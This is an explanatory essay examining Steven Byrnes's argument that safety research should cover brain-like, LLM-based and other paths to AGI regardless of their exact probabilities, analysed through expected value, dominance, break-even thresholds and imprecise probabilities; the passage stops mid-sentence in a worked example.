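# Whether the probabilities of different paths to AGI affect how much safety research is warranted

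## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can reason and act across the range of tasks that capable humans can do. Researchers disagree about what kind of algorithm the first AGI will use. Many expect it to develop from large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, which engineers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Others think LLMs lack something essential and that AGI will need a different design, perhaps one closer to how the human brain works.

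The disagreement matters for AGI safety research, which is technical work on how to build AGI without causing an unintended catastrophe. Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, compares this task with nuclear engineering in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (2022), the first post in his series "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety". Enrico Fermi invented control rods before he started the first chain reaction, and passively safe reactors have since cut the risk of accidents further. Byrnes would likewise want safety methods for AGI to be ready before the machine is built. But some methods may suit only one kind of machine, and nobody knows which kind is coming.

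Someone who is unsure which kind of AGI will come first can assign a probability to each. For example, a person might put 70% on AGI that resembles LLMs, 20% on AGI that resembles the brain and 10% on something else. Byrnes thinks these probabilities matter a good deal less in choosing what to research than they seem to. His view contrasts with the natural assumption that there is little reason to fund work on the alternatives if LLMs will very probably get there first.

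### Three kinds of AGI, and a guess about flight

Byrnes sorts possible AGIs into three categories: brain-like, prosaic and "other". Brain-like AGI uses the main algorithmic ingredients of human intelligence, whether researchers copy them from the brain or reinvent them independently. Prosaic AGI extends current machine-learning methods without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence.

Byrnes uses "brain-like" for a system that resembles the brain in how it learns, plans and acquires its goals. In his view the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning. It learns a model of the world, plans with that model, and comes to want things because a built-in reward function scores some events as good and others as bad. The term excludes whole brain emulation, the attempt to simulate an actual brain, and it doesn't require artificial neurons that fire like biological ones. Byrnes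 expects designers to leave out whatever they can, and he points to people born without a cerebellum who hold down jobs and live independently.

Programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to write its reward function, and according to Byrnes's *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), nobody yet knows how to write one that would make the AGI care whether people live or die. He thinks LLMs get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation, which may make them easier to keep obedient but also limits what they can work out for themselves. As a test of that limit, he asked in January 2026 whether LLMs could found a company and grow it over some years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help, and he judged that the LLMs of the time fell far short. If he is right about how the two kinds of AI differ, safety work on LLMs won't solve the reward problem, and brain-like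 AGI needs its own research.

Byrnes illustrates how hard it is to guess the form of a future technology by imagining someone in 1870 wondering what human flight will look like. Reasonable guesses would have included "like birds", "like today's best airships", and "neither", and all three turned out partly right. The Wright brothers studied large soaring birds but left out the flapping, used propellers as airships did, and added many features of their own.

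This is a good reason to be modest about forecasts but a weaker reason to prepare for every possibility, because the value of preparation depends on which part of a guess comes true. An engineer in 1870 who found a way to stop an airship's gas from catching fire would not have helped the Wrights, but one who made a more reliable propeller might have helped them a lot.

The weights can add up to 100% only if each possible AGI goes into one category, and the analogy suggests that some may not, because the Wrights' aeroplane would have been hard to classify. Byrnes accepts that AGI may be too. If deep neural networks turn out to be unable to do something essential, he expects somebody to combine them with other components that can, after which people may argue pointlessly over whether the result is still prosaic. He cares whether the system has the features that his safety work assumes. Two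 people who expect the same machine could therefore report different weights because they classify it differently.

### The inference

In Section 1.5 of his post, Byrnes discusses the probability of brain-like AGI. He has already said that all three categories are likely enough to call for contingency planning. If people adopt the attitude "let's do safety research for all three possibilities, just in case", as he thinks they should, then the relative probabilities are "not all that decision-relevant", meaning that changing them would not much change what people do. He gives his own estimate anyway because he finds the subject fun.

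That passage is from the July 2024 version. When Byrnes revised the post in June 2026, he kept the inference and added that anyone unsure about LLMs should still endorse safety research on brain-like AGI. The addition makes it clearer that an LLM enthusiast need only admit some doubt to accept his conclusion.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. AGI might be brain-like, prosaic or something else, and each of these is likely enough to be worth preparing for.
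2. Preparing for a kind of AGI means doing safety research that suits it.
3. So people should do safety research for all three.
4. Two people who accept this will support the same three kinds of research, even if one of them thinks brain-like AGI probable and the other thinks it a long shot.
5. So finding out which of the two is right would change little about what they should do.

The argument is mostly complete by step 3. Once somebody has agreed to research all three kinds of AGI, further argument about the exact weights almost by definition won't change that agreement. The contestable part is the opening claim that each kind is "likely enough", which is itself a claim about probability. Byrnes doesn't need to know whether the probability of brain-like AGI is 20% or 60%, but it must be above some minimum, which the post doesn't specify.

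The argument's practical target is clearer in Byrnes's *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), where he complains about people who doubt that LLMs will lead to AGI and conclude that there is nothing to worry about. One of his examples is Sarah Constantin's essay "Why I am not an AI doomer". Constantin grants that AGI is possible, that it would kill everyone by default, and that making it value human life is technically difficult. She denies only that it will arrive soon and by scaling up LLMs. Byrnes thinks she should have picked another title, because someone can doubt that LLMs will lead to AGI and still think AGI would be dangerous.

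He also says that some people who work on AI risk professionally, when asked directly, put half or more of their probability on AGI that isn't an LLM or a near relative of one. Yet they talk and plan as though LLMs were the only candidate. This is his impression from reading and conferences, not a survey. If it is accurate, the just-in-case attitude is less common than people's stated probabilities suggest.

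Byrnes applies the rule even to the path he doubts. In a comment under *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he wrote that he still didn't expect LLMs to cause a catastrophe, but wasn't confident enough to argue against other people preparing for one.

### Whether, how much, how divided, and when

"Safety research is warranted" sounds like one claim, but it can answer at least four questions:

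- **Whether:** should anybody research the safety of this kind of AGI at all?
- **How much:** how many people and how much money should go into AGI safety research in total?
- **How divided:** what share of the total should each kind of AGI get?
- **When:** should the work happen now, or later, when researchers know more about the design?

Byrnes's inference directly answers only whether to research each path to AGI, not how much. Suppose two funders can each pay for 100 researchers and divide them in proportion to the probability they give each path (the numbers are invented). The first gives 80% to prosaic AGI, 15% to brain-like AGI and 5% to other paths. The second gives them 20%, 60% and 20%. The first funder hires 15 people to work on brain-like AGI and the second hires 60, but both accept that all three paths deserve research, and both choices are consistent with Byrnes's argument.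 Perhaps neither should have matched hiring to probabilities so closely, but "research all three, just in case" doesn't settle that, or whether 100 researchers were too many or far too few.

Byrnes has separate arguments for starting early. He also makes an exception if prosaic AGI is only about five years away, in which case a forecast does settle the matter.

Keeping the questions apart also helps explain why some people say they have broad doubts but work only on LLMs. Byrnes's charitable explanation is that they think AGI from LLMs would come sooner and is easier to work on now, so it deserves attention first. That view is about how to divide the work and when to do it, so someone could hold it and still agree with every step of his argument, as long as they were glad to see others working on brain-like AGI.

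The argument is also unclear about who should do the research. A whole field can cover three kinds of AGI, but a single researcher mostly can't. Byrnes does little work outside the brain-like category and says he is glad that other people do. Elsewhere in the same post, he objects to the suggestion that "we" will simply stop building AGI if it proves too dangerous, saying there is no such "we", only thousands of researchers who disagree about practically everything. The same objection applies here. If no one is in charge of covering all three categories, a person choosing what to work on has to guess what everyone else will choose, and the probabilities assigned to each category may well affect that guess.

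### What "just in case" takes for granted

Deciding whether to do the research involves weighing its chance of success against its cost. The standard tool for this is expected value. Howard explains in *Apocalyptomania* that it is calculated by listing the possible outcomes of an action, multiplying the probability of each by its positive or negative value, and adding up the results.

Take a programme of research that is useful only if AGI turns out brain-like. In invented units, it costs 10, it brings a benefit of 100 if brain-like AGI arrives, and it brings nothing otherwise. For someone who puts 30% on brain-like AGI, the expected benefit is

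0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30,

which is well above the cost. For someone who puts 60% on it the expected benefit is 60, and the decision is the same. This is Byrnes's argument in miniature, since the two can disagree by a factor of two and still fund the same programme. At 5%, however, the expected benefit is only 5, and the programme isn't worth its cost.

If the probability is 30%, the research will most likely be unnecessary, but it is still worth doing. Byrnes makes this point against people who refuse to prepare for a catastrophe until they are more than 99.9% sure it will happen. He calls their attitude a reversal of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God.

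Howard, a philosopher, writes that such calculations look rigorous, yet people can use them to justify almost any policy they like. His complaint is hard to dismiss for AGI, because nobody has measured the benefit and nobody can check the probability. The calculation is still useful for finding out what a conclusion depends on. Byrnes's conclusion depends on three premises that he doesn't defend in the passage where he draws it.

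One premise is that each kind of AGI is dangerous enough for research on it to bring a large benefit. Elsewhere, Byrnes argues this at length for brain-like AGI, which he expects by default to have motivations quite unlike a human's and thinks could cause human extinction. That argument doesn't automatically cover the other two categories. He has said he would be slightly less worried if he believed LLMs could become world-changing AI.

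He also assumes that useful work is possible today. For brain-like AGI, *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (2022), his summary of the series, mentions seven open problems to work on. "Other" is much harder. It includes a few named approaches, such as whole brain emulation, but the rest are algorithms nobody has thought of, so no one can study their reward functions. "Just in case" research for those has to be general enough to help with almost any AGI.

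The last premise is that the people and money have no better use. The cost of 10 has to include whatever the same researchers would have achieved on something else. Byrnes comes closest to addressing this in an analogy he borrows from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which aliens announce that they will land in 50 years. In Byrnes's version, complacent humans reply that 100 people preparing is plenty and that heart disease is the real invader. But the aliens' ships are visible through telescopes, so their arrival is close to certain, whereas we can't be that sure any particular kind of AGI will arrive.

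If any of these premises is weakened, the weights people give to each path again affect whether the research should be funded. If the benefit in the example is 25 instead of 100, the person at 30% expects a benefit of 7.5 and should turn the programme down, while the person at 60% expects 15 and should fund it.

Some people deny the premises. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson said that spending on AI risk now has an opportunity cost and so needs a compelling reason. He also draws the opposite conclusion to Byrnes's about "foom", a scenario in which a single AI system rapidly outgrows the rest of the world put together. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), Hanson argues that a low probability of foom can mean AI-risk work today is much less valuable.

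## How likely do researchers think the different paths are?

Researchers disagree widely about which path will lead to AGI. Some prominent figures expect present methods to reach it within a few years, others call LLMs a dead end, and few on either side give a probability. Byrnes's argument is most useful when people disagree like this, because it offers a way to act while the question is still open.

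In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Byrnes estimates a probability of well over 50% that AGI will be brain-like enough for his work to be very relevant.

In his 2025 post *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that LLMs will never become artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain, even with images and video, further reinforcement learning or better supporting software. He presents this as a belief, admits that he could be wrong, and doesn't argue for it in the post.

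Byrnes argues that a better algorithm exists. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and humans used it, without modification, to invent farming, computers and rockets. He thinks such a valuable algorithm could still be undiscovered. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the possible profits are extreme, but notes that somebody could have put wheels on suitcases many years earlier than anybody did, and that a million-dollar prize hasn't produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

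The cortex shows that something other than an LLM can be generally intelligent. It doesn't show that LLMs can't be, or that anyone will work out the brain's method before LLMs reach AGI. Someone could accept all of Byrnes's claims about biology and still put most of their probability on LLMs, because engineers already know how to build them and nobody can yet build a cortex.

### A dead end, or nearly there

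Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner known for his work on neural networks, agrees with Byrnes about LLMs but wants to build the replacement. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded a company, AMI, to develop "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict how their own actions will affect it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he left partly because he thinks LLMs are a dead end.

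The results of 2026 haven't changed LeCun's mind. On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that the next breakthrough won't come from LLMs, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He pointed out that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, yet nobody has built a fully self-driving car. On 30 November IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported his claim that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence.

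Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning, in which a program uses logic to manipulate facts and rules. According to *AGI has arrived*, in the Spanish newspaper Expansión, he disputed in September 2026 that OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI.

The heads of the companies that build LLMs describe the technology very differently. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AGI could come as early as 2026 (Fortune, 2025). At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that we are already starting to slip past human-level AGI. These forecasts are about dates and abilities, but they also imply that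 AGI probably won't require a new kind of algorithm, because a year or two leaves very little time to discover and develop one.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers assume that the current paradigm will remain the main source of progress for the foreseeable future and call it the most plausible route to highly capable systems. They also say they focus on it partly for pragmatic reasons. "Most plausible" could mean 90%, or 40% with the rest spread over many alternatives. These readings leave very different amounts of probability for brain-like AGI.

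Both sides of this dispute have money at stake. Forecasts of imminent AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into chips and power supplies, while LeCun has raised $1.03 billion for the alternative, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. That's a reason to want the opinions of people with less at stake, though it doesn't make either side wrong.

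### What 475 researchers said

Surveys about AGI usually ask when it will arrive, but the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about a possible path to it. AAAI (2025) found that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other physically embodied AI. If the share who answered the AGI questions was between those two, the 76% figure is based on roughly 150 to 260 people, who may well have chosen the topic because they had strong opinions about it.

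The question's wording matters more than the sample. "Current AI approaches" is broader than LLMs, so the majority's doubts extended beyond LLMs. But "scaling up" is narrower than what the laboratories are doing, since they also change their methods. A researcher who expects AGI from an LLM with a better memory and a new training procedure could honestly answer "unlikely".

That answer isn't a probability either, because one person's "unlikely" is 5% and another's is 35%. Many of the 76% could still support safety research on scaled-up LLMs.

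The doubters don't all expect brain-like AGI, either. When the same survey asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would need, 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. This is much closer to Marcus's view than to Byrnes's. The Decoder's report on the study listed shortcomings that the panel's researchers saw in current systems, including poor long-term planning, no continual learning and no structured memory of past events. Several quite different designs might fix those. So although the survey is decent evidence that many academics thought something was missing in early 2025, it gives little indication of what was missing.

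### What the results of 2026 do to the weights

Models have improved a lot since those researchers answered. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test is a set of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out by playing. When it came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about half a percent, while humans could solve every environment. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7%.

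That score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software it uses to connect every company's models to the test. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. A sceptic can argue that the model ought to do this work itself, and LeCun does complain that LLMs lack persistent memory. An optimist can answer that if engineers can supply the memory from outside, its absence was never a fundamental limit. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

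METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

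Two people can agree on how strongly Astra's result favors LLMs as a path to AGI and still disagree widely after taking it into account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they start at 20% and 80% on AGI arriving through LLMs, and both judge the result to be three times as likely if LLMs are on course for AGI as if they aren't. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by three. The first person's odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%, and the second's go from 4:1 to 12:1, or about 92%, which leaves them nearly 50 percentage points apart.

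They may not agree on the factor of three either. LeCun thinks LLMs do well at programming and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences, so another good result in programming is roughly what he would expect. ARC-AGI-3 is harder for him to dismiss because the player must learn how an unfamiliar environment works, but that environment is still small and artificial, and his claim is about the real world.

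Byrnes's test of building up a company unaided is much further from anything METR can measure. Five years of full-time work is about 10,000 hours, which is some 600 times as long as 16 hours, or a little over nine doublings. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that time horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, they would pass 10,000 hours in about three years.

However, treating a company as one very long programming task wouldn't be a fair test of Byrnes's view. METR's tasks have a defined goal and a way of scoring the result, whereas a founder has to decide what is worth doing and find out much later whether it was. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes compares today's AIs to humans who could handle bits of running a company but needed angels to step in repeatedly and keep the project on track. Progress on longer tasks with clear goals might or might not gradually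 lead to AIs that don't need such help.

History gives one reason to expect the trend to continue. According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, new paradigms have in the past allowed scaling to continue when the old ones stopped scaling efficiently. LLMs still seem to be improving with scale, so the usual reason for a change hasn't appeared yet. This is a reasonable argument against anyone who thinks LLMs have already stalled, but a weaker one against Byrnes, who thinks the better algorithm is missing simply because nobody has discovered it.

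An AI that passed Byrnes's test by building a billion-dollar company unaided would already be AGI by his definition, so a pass would come too late to help anyone prepare. A failure wouldn't rule out a pass by next year's model. People deciding what to research now have to rely on weaker evidence, which they can reasonably interpret in different ways.

### Where does a hybrid go?

Some of the disagreement is about how to define the current paradigm. The Google DeepMind researchers include both LLMs and deep reinforcement learning with search, the combination behind the Go program AlphaGo. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines the paradigm more narrowly, as training large transformers (the neural-network design behind LLMs) on human-generated data and then fine-tuning them in several stages, some of which may use reinforcement learning. After that, the model's parameters stay fixed. The paper counts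 topics with a large, active research community as evolutions of this paradigm, and says some of them will be necessary for human-level AGI.

On that view, current LLMs aren't enough, but AGI could still come without a paradigm shift. An AAAI respondent who held this view might have been among the 76%, although Byrnes would probably call the resulting AGI prosaic.

A researcher might give 30% to AGI that is mostly a larger version of today's LLMs, 40% to an LLM combined with new components for memory and planning, 20% to a learner built on different principles, and 10% to everything else (again, invented numbers). This researcher would say "unlikely", at 30%, if asked whether scaling current approaches will lead to AGI, but would say 70% if asked whether the current paradigm, including its evolutions, will. Newspapers could therefore report the same person as a sceptic or a believer, depending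 on which question was asked.

World models show how hard the boundary is to draw. *From AGI to ASI* says a paradigm shift might bring explicit world models, but also describes robust internal world models as a key research direction for AI agents. LeCun's proposal is similarly hard to classify. The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives his architecture as an example of a targeted innovation that might bridge the gap, then cites the same 2022 work for the more sceptical claim that current systems lack fundamental capacities.

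Reinforcement learning blurs the line between prosaic and brain-like AGI. If laboratories kept increasing its share of LLM training until a system got most of its abilities and goals from a reward function, the system would begin to have the features that Byrnes's safety work assumes, and there might be no clear point at which it stopped being an LLM. For a safety researcher, it is therefore more useful to forecast whether the first AGI will get its goals mainly from a reward function that someone wrote than whether it will be an LLM, but surveys don't seem to ask about the source of its goals.

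### LLMs might invent their own replacement

One path can also lead to another. An LLM might discover the algorithm for AGI without ever becoming AGI itself. LeCun could then be right that LLMs won't become AGI, even if Amodei is right about how soon AGI will arrive.

Reports from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that AI already does a growing part of their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude leads, and humans supervise the work Claude leads. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities.

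New paradigms don't come from well-defined tasks. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases studied. Two cases are very few, but they fit the laboratories' own descriptions of AI as better at carrying out research than at choosing or judging it.

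Byrnes doubts that LLMs will find the next paradigm, and expects them to help only in the way that Google or the programming library PyTorch helps. If he's wrong, he isn't sure he cares, because he wants to know what happens after the new paradigm arrives, and most safety researchers are already working on the period before it.

The first reply looks weaker than it did in 2025, because an LLM that leads a quarter of someone's research, even on a generous definition of "lead", is doing more than a search engine does. The second reply holds up better, since a brain-like AGI would need a safe reward function whether a human or an LLM came up with the AGI's design. But it assumes that the earlier period doesn't much affect the later one. If LLMs do most of the work on the successor, its safety may depend partly on whether they can be trusted.

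Progress in automated research is therefore ambiguous evidence about which path is more likely. It raises the chance that LLMs will reach AGI themselves, but also the chance that people or AIs will find a different algorithm first. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* adds that any leading laboratory willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it enormous computing power. Someone who raises their estimate for LLMs after seeing Anthropic's 26% may not need to lower their estimate for brain-like AGI, because the added probability could come out of "no AGI for decades" instead.

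### "Other", including AGI that isn't one machine

Byrnes's third category, which includes whole brain emulation and undiscovered algorithms, may also have to include AGI made of many systems, none of which is an AGI. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this "patchwork AGI" and argues that safety researchers have neglected it.

In their example, one agent takes on a financial report and asks a second to search for news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results into a report that none of them could produce alone. With enough different agents, and good enough ways for them to find and hire one another, such a network might eventually do everything that humans can.

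Tomašev and colleagues expect this for a technical and an economic reason. The technical reason is that individual models' abilities are still uneven, and the paper cites time horizons below three hours for most models on software tasks. METR's later results show that this figure is out of date, and there is less reason to combine models when a single one can do nearly everything. The economic reason has held up better. Using the most powerful model for every small job is wasteful, so businesses will keep buying cheaper specialized models, and networks of agents will grow even if one model could in principle do all the work.

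*Position* (2026), a paper on agentic AI as a pathway to AGI, also favors such systems over a single scaled-up model. Part of its argument is that the gains from scaling are shrinking, which is hard to reconcile with the past year's results unless much of the recent improvement came from the software around the models.

Neither paper fits neatly into Byrnes's scheme. The agents in a patchwork AGI could all be ordinary LLMs, which would make it prosaic, but many of the dangers would come from how the agents interact, and safety methods for a single model may miss those. Tomašev and colleagues call the scenario highly plausible but give no percentage.

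A patchwork might also have no clear moment of arrival. Its abilities could grow gradually as agents join, or jump when someone introduces a better way of assigning tasks, and humans might remain in the network doing specialised jobs. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of them can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Assigning probabilities to different kinds of "first AGI" assumes that people will be able to tell afterwards which kind came first, but with a patchwork they might still disagree.

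## When can a decision be made without knowing the probabilities?

Byrnes says that people can agree on what to research even if they disagree about which kind of AGI is coming. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage described a similar kind of agreement in an ordinary decision. A businessman is thinking of buying some property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was. So he should buy, and he doesn't need to estimate either candidate's chances.

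Savage called the rule behind this the sure-thing principle. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, explains that if someone would prefer one act to another whether they knew that an event had happened or knew that it hadn't, they should also prefer it when they know nothing about the event. Savage extended the rule to any finite list of cases that cover every possibility and don't overlap. The preferred act must be at least as good as the other in every case, and better in at least one case that the person doesn't consider virtually impossible. Decision theorists say that such an act dominates the other.

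An expected value is an average weighted by probabilities. If one act has a higher value than another in every case, and the probabilities of the cases are the same for both acts, then the first act has the higher expected value whatever those probabilities are.

Savage knew of hardly any other decision rule that people accept so readily, but he added that it seldom settles anything. Another of his examples shows why. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg straight into the bowl is best if it's good but ruins the other five if it's rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first means washing a saucer, and throwing it away may waste a good egg. None of these acts dominates another, so the cook has to consider how likely the egg is to be rotten.

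Savage also pointed out that people who agree about which outcomes are better must agree about some choices, whatever probabilities they assign. Byrnes hopes that researching all three kinds of AGI is one of those choices. That depends on whether the research is more like buying the property, which was the better choice whatever happened, or more like breaking the egg, where the best choice depended on how likely the egg was to be rotten.

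### Two readings of "research all three"

Byrnes's argument can be read as one about dominance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme of general safety research costs 1 and has a benefit of 5 if AGI is prosaic, 3 if it is brain-like and 2 if it is something else. The net gain is then 4, 2 or 1. Someone who gives the three paths probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% expects a net gain of 3.3, and someone who gives them 10%, 20% and 70% expects 1.5. The expected net gain is at least 1 whatever the probabilities, so everybody should prefer the programme to doing nothing.

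The other reading is about a threshold. Suppose a programme of path-specific research also costs 1, and brings a benefit of 20 if AGI arrives by its path and nothing otherwise. If the path has probability *p*, the expected benefit is 20*p*, which exceeds the cost only if *p* is more than 1/20, or 5%. In general, for a cost *C* and a benefit *B* on the right path, the research is worth doing if

*pB* > *C*, that is, if *p* > *C*/*B*.

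The ratio *C*/*B* is the break-even probability. If it is between 3% and 6%, two people who put 20% and 60% on the path can both fund the research, but two people who put 3% and 6% on it will disagree about whether to fund it, although their estimates are much closer together.

Meteorologists use the same rule to decide when to act on a forecast. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson consider a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, and advise taking it whenever the forecast probability of bad weather is above 0.1. They add that users can check after a season whether the forecasts helped them. Nobody can make that check for AGI, so an error in *p* or *B* could go unnoticed until it was too late to correct.

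Byrnes seems to have the threshold in mind. He says many alignment researchers don't expect AGI to come from a non-LLM algorithm that humans invent, but still give it more than a 10% chance. He thinks that should be high enough for everyone to agree that the scenario is worth thinking through. He is content to disagree with anyone whose probability is extremely low, an exception he wouldn't need to make if he were relying on dominance.

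The table below shows why "research all three" needs the threshold. It uses the path-specific programmes from the example and gives the gain or loss after costs.

| Choice | AGI is prosaic | AGI is brain-like | AGI is something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General programme | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Prosaic programme only | 19 | −1 | −1 |
| Prosaic and brain-like programmes | 18 | 18 | −2 |
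| One programme for each path | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Funding one programme for each path dominates doing no research. It costs 3 in total, and one of the three programmes is certain to be useful, so the net gain is 17 whichever path leads to AGI. One can therefore choose it over no research without knowing the probabilities.

But most of the people Byrnes is trying to persuade want to work only on LLMs, rather than do nothing. Compared with the prosaic programme alone, adding a brain-like programme loses 1 if AGI is prosaic or something else, and gains 19 if it is brain-like. As with the egg and the saucer, neither option is better in every case, so the extra programme has to pass its own 5% test. At weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, all three programmes pass. At 96%, 3% and 1%, only the prosaic one does, so an LLM enthusiast with those weights can accept the arithmetic and still turn down the other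 two.

The general programme beats doing nothing, but it does worse than the prosaic programme if AGI is prosaic, so it doesn't dominate every option either. Choosing between the two programmes requires probabilities.

Most real research probably falls between general and path-specific. Suppose a programme costs *C* and is worth *B* on its own path, which has probability *p*, and a smaller amount *b* on any other. It is worth doing if *pB* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *C*. When *b* is below *C*, the break-even probability is (*C* − *b*)/(*B* − *b*). With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 20, research that is worth 0.5 on the other paths breaks even at about 2.6%, compared with 5% if it is worth nothing on them. If it is worth more than 1 on the other paths, it is worth doing whatever the probabilities. How much safety research meets that condition is an empirical question.

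The break-even probability also depends on *B*. It falls to 0.5% if the benefit is 200 instead of 20, and rises to 25% if the benefit is 4. Two people who both put the probability of brain-like AGI at 10% could therefore disagree about funding because they estimate *B* differently.

### When nobody can give a single number

A careful person might say that the probability of brain-like AGI is "somewhere between 10% and 60%" and decline to be more precise. Philosophers call such beliefs imprecise probabilities and model them as a set of probability functions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion and together represent what the person believes.

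Someone who is unsure of a probability can still make a decision if every value in their range favours the same choice. If research breaks even at a probability of 5% and the range is 10% to 60%, then even at 10% the expected benefit of the research is twice its cost. This is probably the best way to put Byrnes's argument, because it's much easier to know that the probability of brain-like AGI is above the break-even point than to know the probability itself.

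The decision is harder if the range is 2% to 40%, because the research loses 0.6 on average at 2% and gains 7 at 40%. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes a rule called maximality, under which you prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability distribution in your set. By that rule, someone with this range prefers neither funding the research nor refusing to, and may do either.

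*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares maximality with several alternatives, some of which would give a definite answer. Γ-maximin picks the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. Here that means not funding the research, because the lowest expected value of funding it is −0.6 and that of not funding it is 0. Γ-maximax compares the highest expected values instead, and under that rule the research is funded. So a person who can't narrow the range can still decide, but the decision depends on how cautious they want to be.

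The rules can differ even more sharply on hedging. Suppose a researcher must choose one of three projects and thinks AGI will be either prosaic or brain-like, with the probability of brain-like AGI between 20% and 80%. A project specialised for one type of AGI is worth 10 if that type is built and 0 otherwise, while a general project is worth 4 in both cases (all numbers are invented, as before). Γ-maximin favours the general project, because each specialised project could have an expected value as low as 2. E-admissibility, another rule, permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the range. This excludes the general project, because at every probability one of the specialised projects has an expected value of at least 5. Maximality permits all three projects.

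A researcher who chose general work because "nobody knows which path is coming" would be applying something like Γ-maximin. That's reasonable, but it doesn't follow from ignorance alone.

Imprecise probabilities can also lead to bad decisions when people make those decisions one at a time. Suppose somebody puts the probability of each of the three paths anywhere between 1% and 90%, and considers the three path-specific programmes from the table separately. Maximality permits her to reject each one, but if she rejects all three, she forgoes a certain gain of 17. The philosopher Adam Elga has made the same kind of objection with two bets. A person may refuse either one, although taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Comparing whole portfolios avoids this mistake, which supports Byrnes's habit of discussing all three kinds of AGI together.

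Savage considered letting some pairs of acts be incomparable, to allow for honest indecision, but guessed that this would prove unproductive. He admitted that only an enthusiastic attempt could show whether he was right.

### When research changes which path is taken

So far we have assumed that the choice of research doesn't affect which AGI arrives. If it does, dominance reasoning can lead to the wrong decision.

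Pearl quotes a counterexample from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *The Sure Thing Principle* (1983), which changes Savage's story so that the election is for mayor. The businessman now thinks that buying the property will improve the Democrat's chances, and that a Democratic mayor would be a disaster for the city whether or not the businessman owns it. Buying is a good deal after the result is known, whoever has won, but it may be a terrible one before the election because it makes the disaster more likely.

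The same can happen with AGI. Take two paths and some more invented numbers. AGI by path A carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and AGI by path B a 30% risk, and path B has a probability of 20%. The total risk is

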